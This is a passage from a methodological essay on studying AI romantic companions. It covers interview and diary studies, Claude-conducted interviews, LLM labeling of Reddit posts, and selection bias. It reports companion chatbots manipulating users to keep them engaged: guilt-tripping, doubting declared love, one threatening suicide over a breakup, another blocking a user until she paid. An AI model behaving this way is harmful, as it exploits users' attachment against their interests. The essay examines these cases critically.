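A leading question suggests its own answer. "How has your companion helped you?", for example, assumes that it has. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, the researchers asked participants what to call the companion and then used the participants' terms, which avoids signaling disapproval. They also asked whether participants had ever had an argument or a breakup, a question that is easy to answer with "no". Some of their written prompts were more leading. One asked participants to complete a sentence about when they "realized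 the relationship had changed", then asked what they now saw the companion as, "rather than just" something else. Participants could rewrite or skip the sentence, but anyone who filled in the blanks described a deepening bond.

Researchers sometimes let other people influence their questions. *Large Language Lovers* used a survey whose wording three moderators of companion communities had approved. The versions posted on two forums left out some questions about how human the companion seemed, because of concerns that they implied AI is conscious. The moderators' help probably made the survey fairer to respondents, but it also meant that members of those forums weren't asked some of the most interesting questions.

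### Coding and saturation

Researchers call the labeling of transcripts "coding." Lai and Cheon started with 879 labels for their interviews and diary and merged them in stages into ten themes. The labels depend on what the researchers want to find out. For example, a woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* was angry with her AI companion and told it she was going to bed. It replied, "Goodnight," which upset her more. The researchers labeled this as an example of the inadequacy of AI intimacy, since the companion had missed her mood. In a study of manipulation, the same reply could have counted as good behavior, because the companion let her end the conversation.

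To check for this kind of dependence, some researchers have two people code the same passages separately and report how often they agree. The *Large Language Lovers* team had pairs of researchers code the first ten interviews twice and settle differences by discussion, but chose not to calculate agreement. They said they wanted to bring out several interpretations rather than establish a single correct one. That is reasonable if the result is a set of themes, but if researchers report a count, such as how many participants had a breakup, readers need to know that two people would have counted the same cases.

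Researchers often justify a small sample by saying they reached saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), Guest, Bunce and Johnson reviewed 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and found that most of their codes had appeared in the first 12. Many researchers have since treated 12 as a target, although the interviewees in that study were fairly similar and answered similar questions. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, psychologists who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, object that themes are interpretations, so a researcher who keeps thinking can always find more. Saturation is also weak evidence that a study has captured rare experiences. If one user in ten has had a particular experience, there is a 28% chance that none of 12 randomly chosen interviewees will have had it.

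### What the small interview studies agree on

Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users for *Beyond Human Bonds*. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) is based on 17 interviews with people who had AI partners on several products. Together with *Large Language Lovers* and the two studies of 16 people each, they allow a rough comparison.

| Study | Interviews | What drew people in or deepened the bond | What happened when memory failed or the product changed |
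|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolajczyk and colleagues | 12 | Support without judgment; telling the companion personal things | Users noticed memory problems, which did little to hold the relationship back |
| *Large Language Lovers* | 13 | Varied with users' beliefs about the companion | Company changes disrupted relationships more than friends or public opinion did |
| Lai and Cheon | 16 | Constant availability, no judgment | Some felt hurt, and some came to see the boyfriend as a tool |
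| *The Arc of Artificial Romance* | 16 | Constant availability, little effort, no guilt about burdening friends | Breaks in continuity were a major source of conflict and breakups |
| *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* | 17 | Growing trust, which led people to share more | Several felt the loss of a companion as a breakup |

The most consistent finding is that people value being able to talk at any hour without being judged. It appears among Replika users, Chinese women using a built-in boyfriend, and young adults in seven countries, so it probably doesn't come from one product or forum. Participants in several studies also told their AI companions things they kept from other people. One man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said he did so because a secret he told his girlfriend had spread through his friends, whereas he thought his secrets were nothing to a big company. The 17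 people in the privacy study generally saw AI partners as less risky than humans, although they still worried about surveillance.

The News International's *Can you really fall in love with an AI?* (2026) reports that several people in the privacy study were jealous of other users who talked to the same AI character. Lai felt the same about With-you. This is a small finding, but the interviewers probably would not have thought to ask about jealousy in a questionnaire.

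The studies disagree about memory. Nikolajczyk and colleagues found that memory faults mattered little, while Lai and Cheon describe a woman who was shocked when her AI boyfriend called her by a stranger's name. In other Chinese studies, users treated forgetting as harmless or even as a game. Lai and Cheon suggest the difference arises because Soul promises a boyfriend with human-like recall but gives users little control over what it remembers. If they are right, developers should worry less about forgetting than about promising a memory they can't deliver. Five interview studies can't settle this, because the products, countries and questions all differ.

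Agreement among the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the researchers recruited participants from Reddit, Discord or the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote), and they had read each other's papers. A theme that appears in five studies may partly reflect the kind of person who answers a recruitment post.

### Interviews conducted by an AI

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tried to overcome the limit on sample size by having Claude conduct the interviews. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test with 1,250 professionals. Researchers gave Claude their goals, their hypotheses about each group and advice on interviewing. Claude drafted a plan, the researchers edited it, and Claude then interviewed each participant for 10 to 15 minutes. Claude also helped analyze the transcripts.

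Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a much larger round. For a week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. Claude asked a fixed set of questions, added its own follow-ups, and sorted the answers into categories. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls that plausible, comparing the study with an archive of between 52,000 and 59,000 testimonies about genocide.

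A sample this large is good for finding rare cases. When Claude asked what AI had already done for people, 6.1% of answers concerned emotional support. Among the 13.7% who mainly wanted AI to help them grow or feel better, 5% wanted a romantic connection with it. That is about 0.7% of everyone interviewed, or roughly 550 people, many times more than in any ordinary interview study. Some of the stories are also very specific. For example, a South Korean user described talking to Claude instead of repairing a strained friendship and losing the friend as a result.

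That user addressed the interviewer as "you", telling Claude that relying on it had been a mistake. Other people may have found this harder to say. A bereaved woman praised Claude's patience while talking to Claude. Interviewing another 80,000 people would not fix this, because Claude would still be the interviewer. It would also miss people who had closed their accounts, perhaps after a bad experience. In later research that built on the interviews, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People who distrust a company are presumably less likely to accept its invitation to an interview.

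A larger sample doesn't reduce the rate of coding errors either. If the 80,508 people were a random sample, the 6.1% figure would be off by chance by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. But if Claude wrongly filed one answer in 50 under emotional support, that would add about two points, however many people took part.

The test on professionals shows how much people's accounts in interviews can differ from their behavior. In the interviews, 65% of participants said they mainly used AI to work with them on tasks rather than do the tasks for them. In Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, only 47% of tasks were collaborative. Anthropic lists several possible reasons, including that people may edit Claude's work after the chat ends, or may see their use as more collaborative than it is. The first figure is also a share of people, while the second is a share of tasks.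 A similar gap could easily exist for companionship, where people have more reason to be embarrassed.

### What a dated entry adds, and what it can change

People remember experiences selectively. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman had patients rate their pain every minute during a procedure. The patients' overall judgment afterward depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted. Someone who enjoyed a year with an AI companion and then lost it in an update might likewise remember the whole relationship as painful. A diary kept during that year would show the ordinary evenings. It would also show the order of events, such as whether the user stopped calling friends before or after the chats grew longer.

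The date on a diary entry has to be accurate, though. In *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* (2002), Stone, Shiffman and colleagues gave people with chronic pain a paper diary and hid a sensor in the binder that recorded when they opened it. The participants' entries suggested that they had filled in 90% of them on time, but the sensor data showed that the true figure was 11%. An app that timestamps each entry solves this problem, and chat logs are already timestamped.

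A diary can also be a literary form. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) includes a dated "diary" written as if by a participant who had moved to Brussels and was testing a chatbot called Day. It describes the participant cringing at the chatbot's jokes. The researchers disclosed that they assembled it from interview quotations and chat logs, with help from Claude. It may be an accurate summary, but it isn't a record of what the participant felt on a particular date, such as July 5.

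Keeping a diary can change what people do. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016) combined 138 experiments and found that people who were prompted to track their progress toward a goal made more progress. A user who has to write down every night that she spent four hours with her companion may decide to spend three. The diary would then show use falling, which researchers might mistake for the novelty wearing off. A diary could also increase use, since someone asked to report meaningful conversations may try to have some. Researchers can check for these effects by comparing participants' chat logs from before and during the diary, or by randomly assigning some people to keep no diary.

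### The study of 16 young adults

Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington published two papers in September 2026 about the same 16 people, who had all dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* is about how the relationships developed and affected the participants. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* is about how the companions behaved.

The researchers recruited people by posting on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by writing directly to those who had described their relationships in public. About half of the participants were women. Participants had used 14 products, none with more than three users in the study, so we can't learn much from it about any single company. Each participant gave an interview, which lasted 66 minutes on average. Chen and Hiniker put the interview before the diary, unlike most diary studies, so that people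 could get to know the researcher before sharing intimate chats. Twelve then filled in the diary, and one handed over a complete chat log instead. The other three gave only interviews.

The diary relied mostly on screenshots of past moments, though participants still in a relationship could add conversations from the week of the study. Screenshots are valuable because they preserve the companion's exact words, which people remember poorly, but they don't record how the participant felt at the time, and they leave out uneventful evenings. The researchers paid up to $30 depending on how many entries people completed, which could have encouraged some to include moments that hadn't mattered much.

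Many of the companions encouraged users to keep talking. When a man told his ChatGPT partner that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped complaining and started reassuring it. After a woman said good morning to her companion on the app Maoxiang and told it she loved it, it repeatedly asked whether she really did. She swore that she did, but its replies still expressed doubt. Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision.

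The worst case involved a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI. Another user had created her companion, basing it on a character from a book she didn't know. At first it behaved like a gentleman, but later it insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She told the researchers that this scared her badly, even though she knew it wasn't a real person, and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

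Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users, and they coin the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's urge to look after a relationship. The companions' behavior is well documented, but that doesn't show that the companies intended it. A user wrote the character that threatened suicide, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may produce jealous lovers without anyone at the company wanting it to. Another case offers better evidence of a commercial motive. A woman's companion would block her when they argued, and she used up her free messages winning it back and had to pay for more. Even there, the researchers would need the company's documents or tests of its software to know whether anyone planned it.

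*The Arc of Artificial Romance* reports mixed experiences from the same people. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had skipped classes to talk to it, but she also said it had listened to her worries and helped her a lot, and that she now knew to avoid possessive men. The woman who hesitated to delete Replika described the relationship as a trial run that gave her the confidence to make friends at college. The woman on Maoxiang said her companion had taught her what love was, and that staying away from it felt like coming off drugs.

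A developer who read only *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* would probably want to make companions colder, and one who read only the first half of *The Arc of Artificial Romance* might want to leave them unchanged. The researchers were honest in both papers, but they asked different questions of the same transcripts and approached *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* with deceptive design already in mind. Readers of a single qualitative paper should keep in mind that the same interviews could have led to a different one.

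Participants also disliked some of the protections developers had built. An 18-year-old woman confessed her love to a companion on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, which gently told her that she should love someone in the real world. She kept trying for three or four days, telling it how much the refusals hurt, until it agreed to a relationship.

Some of the benefits are hard to judge. One man said that his companion had helped him so much with anxiety that he stopped taking his medication and left therapy. He was pleased, but a psychiatrist might not be. According to the paper's abstract, the relationships improved well-being and reduced symptoms of mental disorders. But the limitations section correctly notes that these are participants' perceptions and that readers should not treat them as causal effects.

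Thirteen of the 16 participants had had conflicts with their companions, and seven had been through a breakup, though five of those seven later went back. Six relationships had ended by the time of the study, so some must have faded without a breakup or ended more than once. Four participants had either wondered whether they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death, or firmly believed they would. One of them heard a noise while riding home in tears and stopped to look for the companion.

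Taking part in the study may have affected at least one person. The woman who had left Replika logged in again to look through her old chats for it. The companion told her it had missed her and asked how she was.

### What 16 people can reveal

Whether a study of 16 people would notice a problem depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that 10% of users have been through something, such as a companion begging them to stay, and that researchers pick 16 users at random. Each has a 90% chance of not having had the experience. The chance that none of the 16 has had it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 16 times, or about 19%, so the chance of finding at least one case is:

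*1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81*

A study of this size would therefore find such a pattern about four times out of five. If only 1% of users have had the experience, the chance of finding a case falls to 15%, and researchers would need 299 random participants to raise it to 95%.

The same reasoning works when nobody reports the experience. The highest rate that is still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one at which 16 people would all have escaped it just 5% of the time:

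*(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.17*

So even if none of the 16 had mentioned begging, it could still have happened to about one user in six.

| Random participants | Chance of finding a pattern that affects 10% | Highest plausible rate if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72% | 22% |
| 13 | 75% | 21% |
| 16 | 81% | 17% |
| 17 | 83% | 16% |

Similar arithmetic shows that the study's percentages are very imprecise. The "surprising 25%" in the abstract of *The Arc of Artificial Romance* is four people with beliefs about a shared reality or an afterlife. If the sample of 16 were random, four cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 52%, and the single threat of suicide with anything from 0.2% to 30%. That one case is enough to show that such threats can happen, and a developer doesn't need a better estimate before trying to prevent them.

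The 81% and the 17% are correct only if every user was equally likely to take part, but these participants volunteered, and the researchers had approached some of them because of what they had posted. People with a dramatic story may be keener to tell it. If begging affects 10% of all users but 30% of those who volunteer, a study of 16 will almost certainly find a case, and will make begging look more common than it is. If shame keeps affected people away, so that they make up only 3% of volunteers, the chance of finding a case drops to 39%. If nobody in the study reports it, the 17% limit applies only to the sort of people who volunteer.

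The calculation also assumes that participants who have had the experience say so. If only half of them do, the chance of hearing about a pattern that affects 10% of users falls from 81% to 56%, and silence from all 16 is consistent with a true rate of up to 34%. Sixteen participants who met in the same Discord group also provide less information than 16 strangers, because they may use the same products and have picked up the same way of describing them.

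## Reading analyses of online forums

Researchers who want more than 16 accounts can find thousands on Reddit, already written and dated. Reading them all would take months, so many researchers use software for part of the work. They choose a forum, collect posts, group them by topic, have a language model label each one, count the labels and interpret the totals. A mistake at any step can make a percentage misleading, even if it looks exact.

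*My Boyfriend is AI*, by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, describes its steps in enough detail for readers to check many of them. The researchers analyzed 1,506 posts from the forum Ayrin founded, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members. Their model classified 25.4% of the posts as describing a clear net benefit to the user's life and 3.0% as describing a clear net harm. Readers can't conclude from these posts that AI partners help eight people for every one they hurt.

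### The forum and its rules

The choice of forum can determine a study's result. In the MIT data, 36.7% of posts mentioned ChatGPT as the companion, 2.6% Character.AI and 1.6% Replika. The researchers suggest that members may prefer a more capable general assistant, but also that Replika users may gather elsewhere. The second explanation probably accounts for most of the gap. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, looked for romantic posts across Reddit, and 93.6% of those they analyzed came from five forums about Replika or Character.AI.

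Forum rules also shape what members write. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is "restricted", a Reddit setting that lets anyone read but only approved users post, so outside critics are mostly absent. Members must be adults and may not discuss politics. They also may not discuss whether AI is sentient, because the moderators found that the subject derailed conversations.

Finding little about AI consciousness in this forum therefore doesn't show that members rarely think about it, since they may talk about it somewhere else. In *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship*, Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) traced about 3,000 of the forum's active users across Reddit and found that r/ArtificialSentience was among the forums these users most often went on to post in. Informal pressure can have the same effect as a ban. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* said that other Reddit users often attack people who bring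 up "emergent behaviour" in their companions and call them mentally ill.

Another rule requires members to write at least 95% of each post themselves, except in designated threads. This helps researchers study members' feelings, because some members would otherwise probably post text written by their companions, and the results would partly reflect a chatbot's tone. But the rule also removes most of the evidence about how the companions behave. In the study of 16 young adults, for example, screenshots showed companions pressing users to stay. If members can't post long transcripts, researchers will learn about manipulation mainly from members who noticed it.

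### Collecting the posts

Reddit gave the MIT researchers access only to top-ranked posts, from December 2024 to August 2025. Rankings depend on members' votes, so the sample shows which posts members favored. The researchers acknowledge that it may contain too many popular or sensational posts and too few mundane or ambivalent ones. The sample also covers only part of the forum. Coppolillo and Ferrara, whose data run to September 2025, collected more than 5,000 posts and 70,000 comments from it.

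Pictures are the clearest example of the effect of voting. Images of members with their companions were the largest topic in the MIT sample, at 19.85% of posts. Members can like a picture in a second, but a long post about doubts takes several minutes to read. This sample doesn't show whether pictures make up a fifth of what members post or only a fifth of what they vote for.

### Grouping posts by topic

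To sort posts by topic, software converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups posts with similar embeddings. Researchers have to choose the number of groups. The MIT team tried between 3 and 20 and chose six, because adding more did little to make the posts within each group more alike. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, read samples from each group and suggested a title and summary, which the researchers reviewed.

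Chang and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 groups and settled on 29. Three people named the topics independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then discarded one group of 91 posts that had no common subject. Neither six nor 29 is the true number of topics, and a different choice would have merged some groups, split others and changed the percentages.

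Readers should also check what total each percentage is based on. *My Boyfriend is AI* reports that portraits members made with their companions account for 39.13% of "all discussions", but this must be a share of the picture group, because the group's four parts add up to 100% and the whole group is only 19.85% of posts. The portraits therefore make up about 117 posts, or 8% of the sample.

### Labeling posts with a language model

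The percentages for benefit and harm come from a separate step. The MIT researchers wrote 19 classifiers, which here are instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 on what to look for in a post, such as its emotional tone or the harms it mentions. To check the labels, they gave the same task to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

The two models agreed only moderately. Where a post could have only one label, the average correlation was 0.516, on a scale where 1 means the models ordered the posts identically and 0 means their labels were unrelated. Where a post could have several labels, the average overlap was 0.506. Overlap is the number of labels both models assigned, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. For example, if Claude labels a post "less lonely", "always available" and "safe space", and GPT-5-nano labels it "less lonely", "always available" and "help in a crisis", they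 share two of four labels, an overlap of 0.5.

GPT-5-nano may have caused much of the disagreement, since it is probably the weaker model. Both figures are also averages, so agreement on net benefit and harm may have been higher or lower. More seriously, the paper reports no check of the labels against a human reader's judgment. The researchers reviewed the titles of the topic groups, but readers don't know how often a post labeled "net harm" actually describes a net harm.

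Mistakes in labeling matter most when a category is rare:

*Measured share = (true share × share of true cases caught) + (share of other posts × false-alarm rate)*

The false-alarm rate is the share of posts not describing net harm that the model labels as describing it. If the model caught only half of the posts describing net harm and had no false alarms, a true share of 6% would be measured as 3%. If it caught all of them but had a 2% false-alarm rate, a true share of 1% would also be measured as about 3%. These error rates are hypothetical, but nothing in the paper rules them out.

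Real error rates can be far larger. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets, 43.0% of which were hate speech according to the reference labels. Two of the models labeled 75.2% and 70.6% of the tweets as hate speech. The third labeled exactly 43.0%, but only because its errors canceled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the rest. These models are much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4, and tweets differ from posts about love. Still, "addiction" and "harm" are also loaded words, and a model could apply them too rarely or too freely.

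Measuring agreement between coders doesn't solve this. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes toward homelessness, points out that a model can agree reasonably well with people and still apply a label much more often than they do. The best remedy is to have people label some of the posts, and one person could label 100 Reddit posts in a day. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 models to redo 37 labeling tasks from published social science. Labels from the best models they tested led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. Today's models probably do better, but the researchers also found that 100 human labels protected against false discoveries better than 100,000 machine labels.

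Two of the 2026 Reddit studies report more useful checks. In *Me and My Bot*, three models from different companies voted on each label, and the author labeled 125 test posts without seeing the models' answers. The author and the models agreed on about 87% of the labels, even though the test deliberately included many posts on which the models had disagreed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* tested its classifier for teenagers' posts on 1,000 examples. About 95% of the posts it labeled as teenage were labeled correctly, and it found 74% of the posts that should have had that label. The test could not verify anyone's age, but it does show that the classifier missed many more teenagers' posts than it wrongly included.

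### Counting posts, people and silence

Even if every post were labeled correctly, the percentages would describe posts rather than people. Imagine a forum where nine members each write one post about their mixed feelings, and a tenth writes 11 happy ones. Then 55% of the posts are happy, but only 10% of the members wrote them. Chang and colleagues give enough detail for readers to judge how much this matters in their data. The 3,292 posts in their final analysis came from 2,817 people, about 91% of whom wrote only one, although one person wrote 80. *My Boyfriend is AI* does not report how many people wrote its posts, yet its overview presents a percentage of posts as a percentage of people when it states that 72.1% of users are single.

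Another problem is that the 72.1% figure, according to the results section, covers posts whose author was single or did not mention a human partner. Ayrin was married when she founded the forum, but any post in which she did not mention her husband would have counted toward that figure.

The overview also treats silence about harm as a report of no harm. It gives 71.0% as the share who "report no negative effects", whereas the results section says that 71.0% of posts mentioned no harms. A member who shares an anniversary picture wasn't asked about harm. She may have nothing to complain about, or she may have complained the week before. A post reports no harm only if it says something like "I've had no problems with this".

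The claim that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally" also depends on posts that don't describe how the relationship began. In 10.2% of posts, members described a relationship that began by accident, and in 6.5% they described seeking out an AI companion. The other 83.3% included neither description. Among posts that included one, about four in ten described a deliberate start, which is not rare. If each post represented one relationship, the share of accidental starts could be anywhere from 10.2% to 93.5%. New members also tended to stress in their introductions that they had not been looking for an AI partner, which may be partly defensive. The claim could still be right, and Vera's story fits it, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

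The same data look quite different without the silent posts:

| Question | Posts that answer it | Share of all posts | Share of posts that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the relationship begin on purpose? | 16.7% | No 10.2%, yes 6.5% | No 61%, yes 39% |
| What was the net effect on the user's life? | 30.7% | Benefit 25.4%, harm 3.0%, mixed 2.4% | Benefit 83%, harm 10%, mixed 8% |
| What was the effect on human relationships? | 9.1% | Neutral or mixed 4.0%, better 3.1%, worse 2.0% | Neutral or mixed 44%, better 34%, worse 22% |

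Defenders of AI companions could cite the 83%, and critics could cite the finding that only a quarter of posts describe a benefit. Both figures are accurate for the posts, but neither is an estimate for users. The last row is the least favorable to the companions, but it is based on fewer than 140 posts.

A single verdict on each post can also hide what the member wrote. One member said that losing a companion felt like the death of a good friend, and that it had helped more than any therapist. The researchers quote this post when discussing therapeutic benefits, and later quote the sentence about loss as an example of emotional dependency. Both readings are reasonable, since the companion seems to have helped this person and also left them vulnerable. A separate classifier found emotional dependency in 9.5% of posts, about three times the 3.0% judged to show net harm, so a summary that gives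 only the net-harm figure leaves out much of the trouble members described.

### Why the Reddit studies disagree

Researchers who sampled Reddit differently in 2026 reported different findings. The table includes the themes that Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, identified in posts and comments without counting labels.

| Study | How the researchers chose posts | Main picture |
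|---|---|---|
| *My Boyfriend is AI* | 1,506 top-ranked posts from one forum | Benefit far more common than harm |
| Chang and colleagues | 3,383 posts disclosing an AI romance, 2017 to 2025 | 31% technical problems, 26% company rules, 6% happy intimacy |
| *Me and My Bot* | 5,504 posts matching 21 search terms, from eight communities | 45% about the poster's own companion; of these, 33% positive and 18% negative |
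| *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* | 3,930 posts, apparently by teenagers, matching terms linked to overreliance | Comfort, but also dependence and trouble at school |
| Huang and colleagues | The latest 500 posts from each of 11 forums, some on religion or mental health | Disputes over whether AI support helps or harms |

The largest difference is between the many happy posts in the MIT study and the 6% in Chang and colleagues. This is partly because Chang and colleagues' software gave each post only one topic. One user wrote that they had a wife on Replika, loved her, and told her things nobody else knew. The user also wanted her to have a better memory, and the software classified the post under technical problems. The 6% is therefore the share of posts that were mainly about being happy in love. Many of the other posts may come from happy users who were reporting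 a bug.

The choice of search terms and forums also affects which posts a study collects. Chang and colleagues built their filter from 709 posts that each contained a phrase typical of some stage of a relationship. More than half of the phrases concerned conflict or breakups, such as "ignored me" and "deleted my Replika", which may have skewed the collection toward complaints. They also included r/ReplikaOfficial, which *Me and My Bot* left out because it consists largely of company announcements and support threads.

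*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* gave extra points to posts that mentioned attachment together with distress, or overuse together with recovery, and then used a model to look for quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. This is a sensible way to learn what overreliance is like for teenagers, but it can't show how common it is. *Me and My Bot* used search terms that included "soulmate" and "I love", yet 55% of the posts were not about the poster's own companion. That result is more convincing because the search was biased against it.

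Huang and colleagues found more open argument, including a commenter who urged others to go out and meet real people. A restricted forum for people with AI partners will contain less such argument. Their paper gives no percentages for its themes, which is sensible, since a sample that takes 500 posts each from r/Replika and r/Buddhism doesn't represent any particular group of people.

Changes over time are just as easy to misread. In Chang and colleagues' data, the odds that a post was about happy intimacy fell by about 30% a year, while the odds that it was about company rules rose by 36%. These trends may not mean that people become disillusioned with their AI partners, because most users posted only once, so the later posts come mainly from different people. The sample of forums also changed, from seven posts on r/replika in 2017 to 948 posts across 15 forums in 2024.

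### What forums are good for

Forums are especially good at revealing things that researchers would not have thought to ask about. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI buy and wear wedding rings, which few people designing a questionnaire in 2023 would have included. Others describe grieving when a company replaces a model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines public posts about the loss of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from users in August 2025 when it released GPT-5. One member quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o. A single post like this is enough to show that a product change can affect someone's working life, even if the percentages are wrong.

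Forums also preserve the words people use with one another. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI say that a companion "drifts" when its personality changes, and one member called a saved description of a companion's style its "voice DNA". Interviewers will probably get better answers by asking about drift than by asking about model consistency. Researchers who search only for "attachment" will miss people who describe the same distress in other words.

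Forum posts are dated, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of when something happened. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 and compares Reddit posts from before and after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterward. However, unless users lost access to the companion altogether, the study included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it. Developers therefore can't use the increase to predict how users would respond to an ordinary update.

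## Correcting for who speaks and who stays silent

Studying only the updates that upset users produces a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the people or events observed and those the claim is about. Selection also affects which accounts of AI companions reach readers, and the distortion can be large even if every account is honest.

### The filters between users and readers

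A survey of people who currently have an AI companion would miss Ayrin and anyone who left because a companion frightened them. Each stage between trying a companion and appearing in a paper removes some people, rarely at random.

| Filter | Who tends to drop out | Which way the picture moves |
|---|---|---|
| Starting use | People who expect to dislike it | Toward benefit, although users may be lonelier than other people from the start |
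| Continuing | People who got bored or hurt, and some who no longer need it | Mostly toward benefit and attachment |
| Joining a community | Casual, private or ashamed users | Toward strong bonds, or toward harm in a forum about quitting |
| Avoiding removal | Critics, rule-breakers, people who delete their accounts | Toward the moderators' view |
| Posting | People with nothing striking to report | Toward strong feelings of either kind |
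| Winning upvotes | Writers of dull or ambivalent posts | Toward what members like, with some luck |
| Getting recruited | People who distrust researchers or dislike talking about themselves | Toward articulate, committed users |
| Getting quoted | People whose accounts are vague | Toward vivid stories that fit the paper's subject |

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which questioned users repeatedly, warns that the most skeptical and disengaged people were underrepresented in the later rounds. This may have exaggerated how attached users become.

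The choice of community probably matters even more. In the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI sample, 28.5% of posts sought validation for the relationship and only 0.7% expressed an intention to cut back or quit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that 11% of the posts in its Character.AI sample asked for advice on quitting. Age and product may explain some of the difference, but an adult who wants to quit also has little reason to ask in a forum for people who want to stay.

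Most members of a forum may never write anything. Van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, studied forums about drinking, depression, panic and smoking. Of the 63,990 registered members, 19.4% ever posted, and the most active 1% wrote about 74% of the posts. In *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users*, a study of two British forums for people with respiratory conditions, 60% to 70% of registered users had never posted. A larger share of members may post in AI companion forums, but new members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI often mention reading it for a long time before joining in.

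A Reddit post's score depends partly on luck and reflects the votes of only a few visitors. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016), a program randomly gave new posts one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The single upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25%. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see.

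Interview studies that recruit on Reddit are subject to these filters and add their own. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) recruited in communities whose moderators allowed it, and acknowledges that its participants were unusually reflective and articulate. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) likely overrepresents people already invested in their companions and comfortable discussing them in public. According to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), people who post about companions on Reddit are probably also less stigmatized than other users. Selecting quotations narrows the range further. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* collected posts from 260 forums, but its final quotations came from only 59 of them.

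### Filters that favor harm

News coverage, lawsuits and support groups select in the opposite direction, toward people with bad experiences, because contented users rarely make the news and have no reason to sue. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) attributes much of the public concern about chatbots and delusions to a few high-profile cases and the lawsuits against Character.AI.

These sources can also lead people to one another. Michigan Public (2026) reports that James read a newspaper article about another chatbot user, Brooks, and contacted the support group Brooks had helped to found. Both men now moderate the group, the Human Line, which has around 200 members. NPR (2026) reports that Brooks has sued OpenAI. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports submitted through the group's website. *Characterizing Delusional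 Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. A reader might count the article, the lawsuit and both papers as four independent pieces of evidence, although some of the same people could be behind several of them.

A form that asks about harm will collect accounts of harm, so Morrin and colleagues treat the reports as early warnings rather than as evidence of how common such harm is or what causes it. But their data also show how harm can go unreported. About 84% of the second-hand reports, which came mostly from relatives and partners, described social isolation, compared with about 31% of the first-hand reports. The form for second-hand reports asked about isolation directly, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, people with delusions often can't recognize them, and the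 four reports of suicide had to come from someone else.

Researchers can also select for harm through their search terms. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched Reddit for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and kept only entries in which people described their own addiction to chatbots, so all 334 entries describe a problem. It also left out posts from deleted accounts, which may have excluded people who gave up chatbots and Reddit together.

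### How speaking rates change the odds

Suppose that *B* users have benefited overall and *H* have been harmed. If each person who benefited writes an average of *b* posts about it, and each person who was harmed writes *h*, a researcher will find *B × b* posts describing benefit and *H × h* describing harm. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

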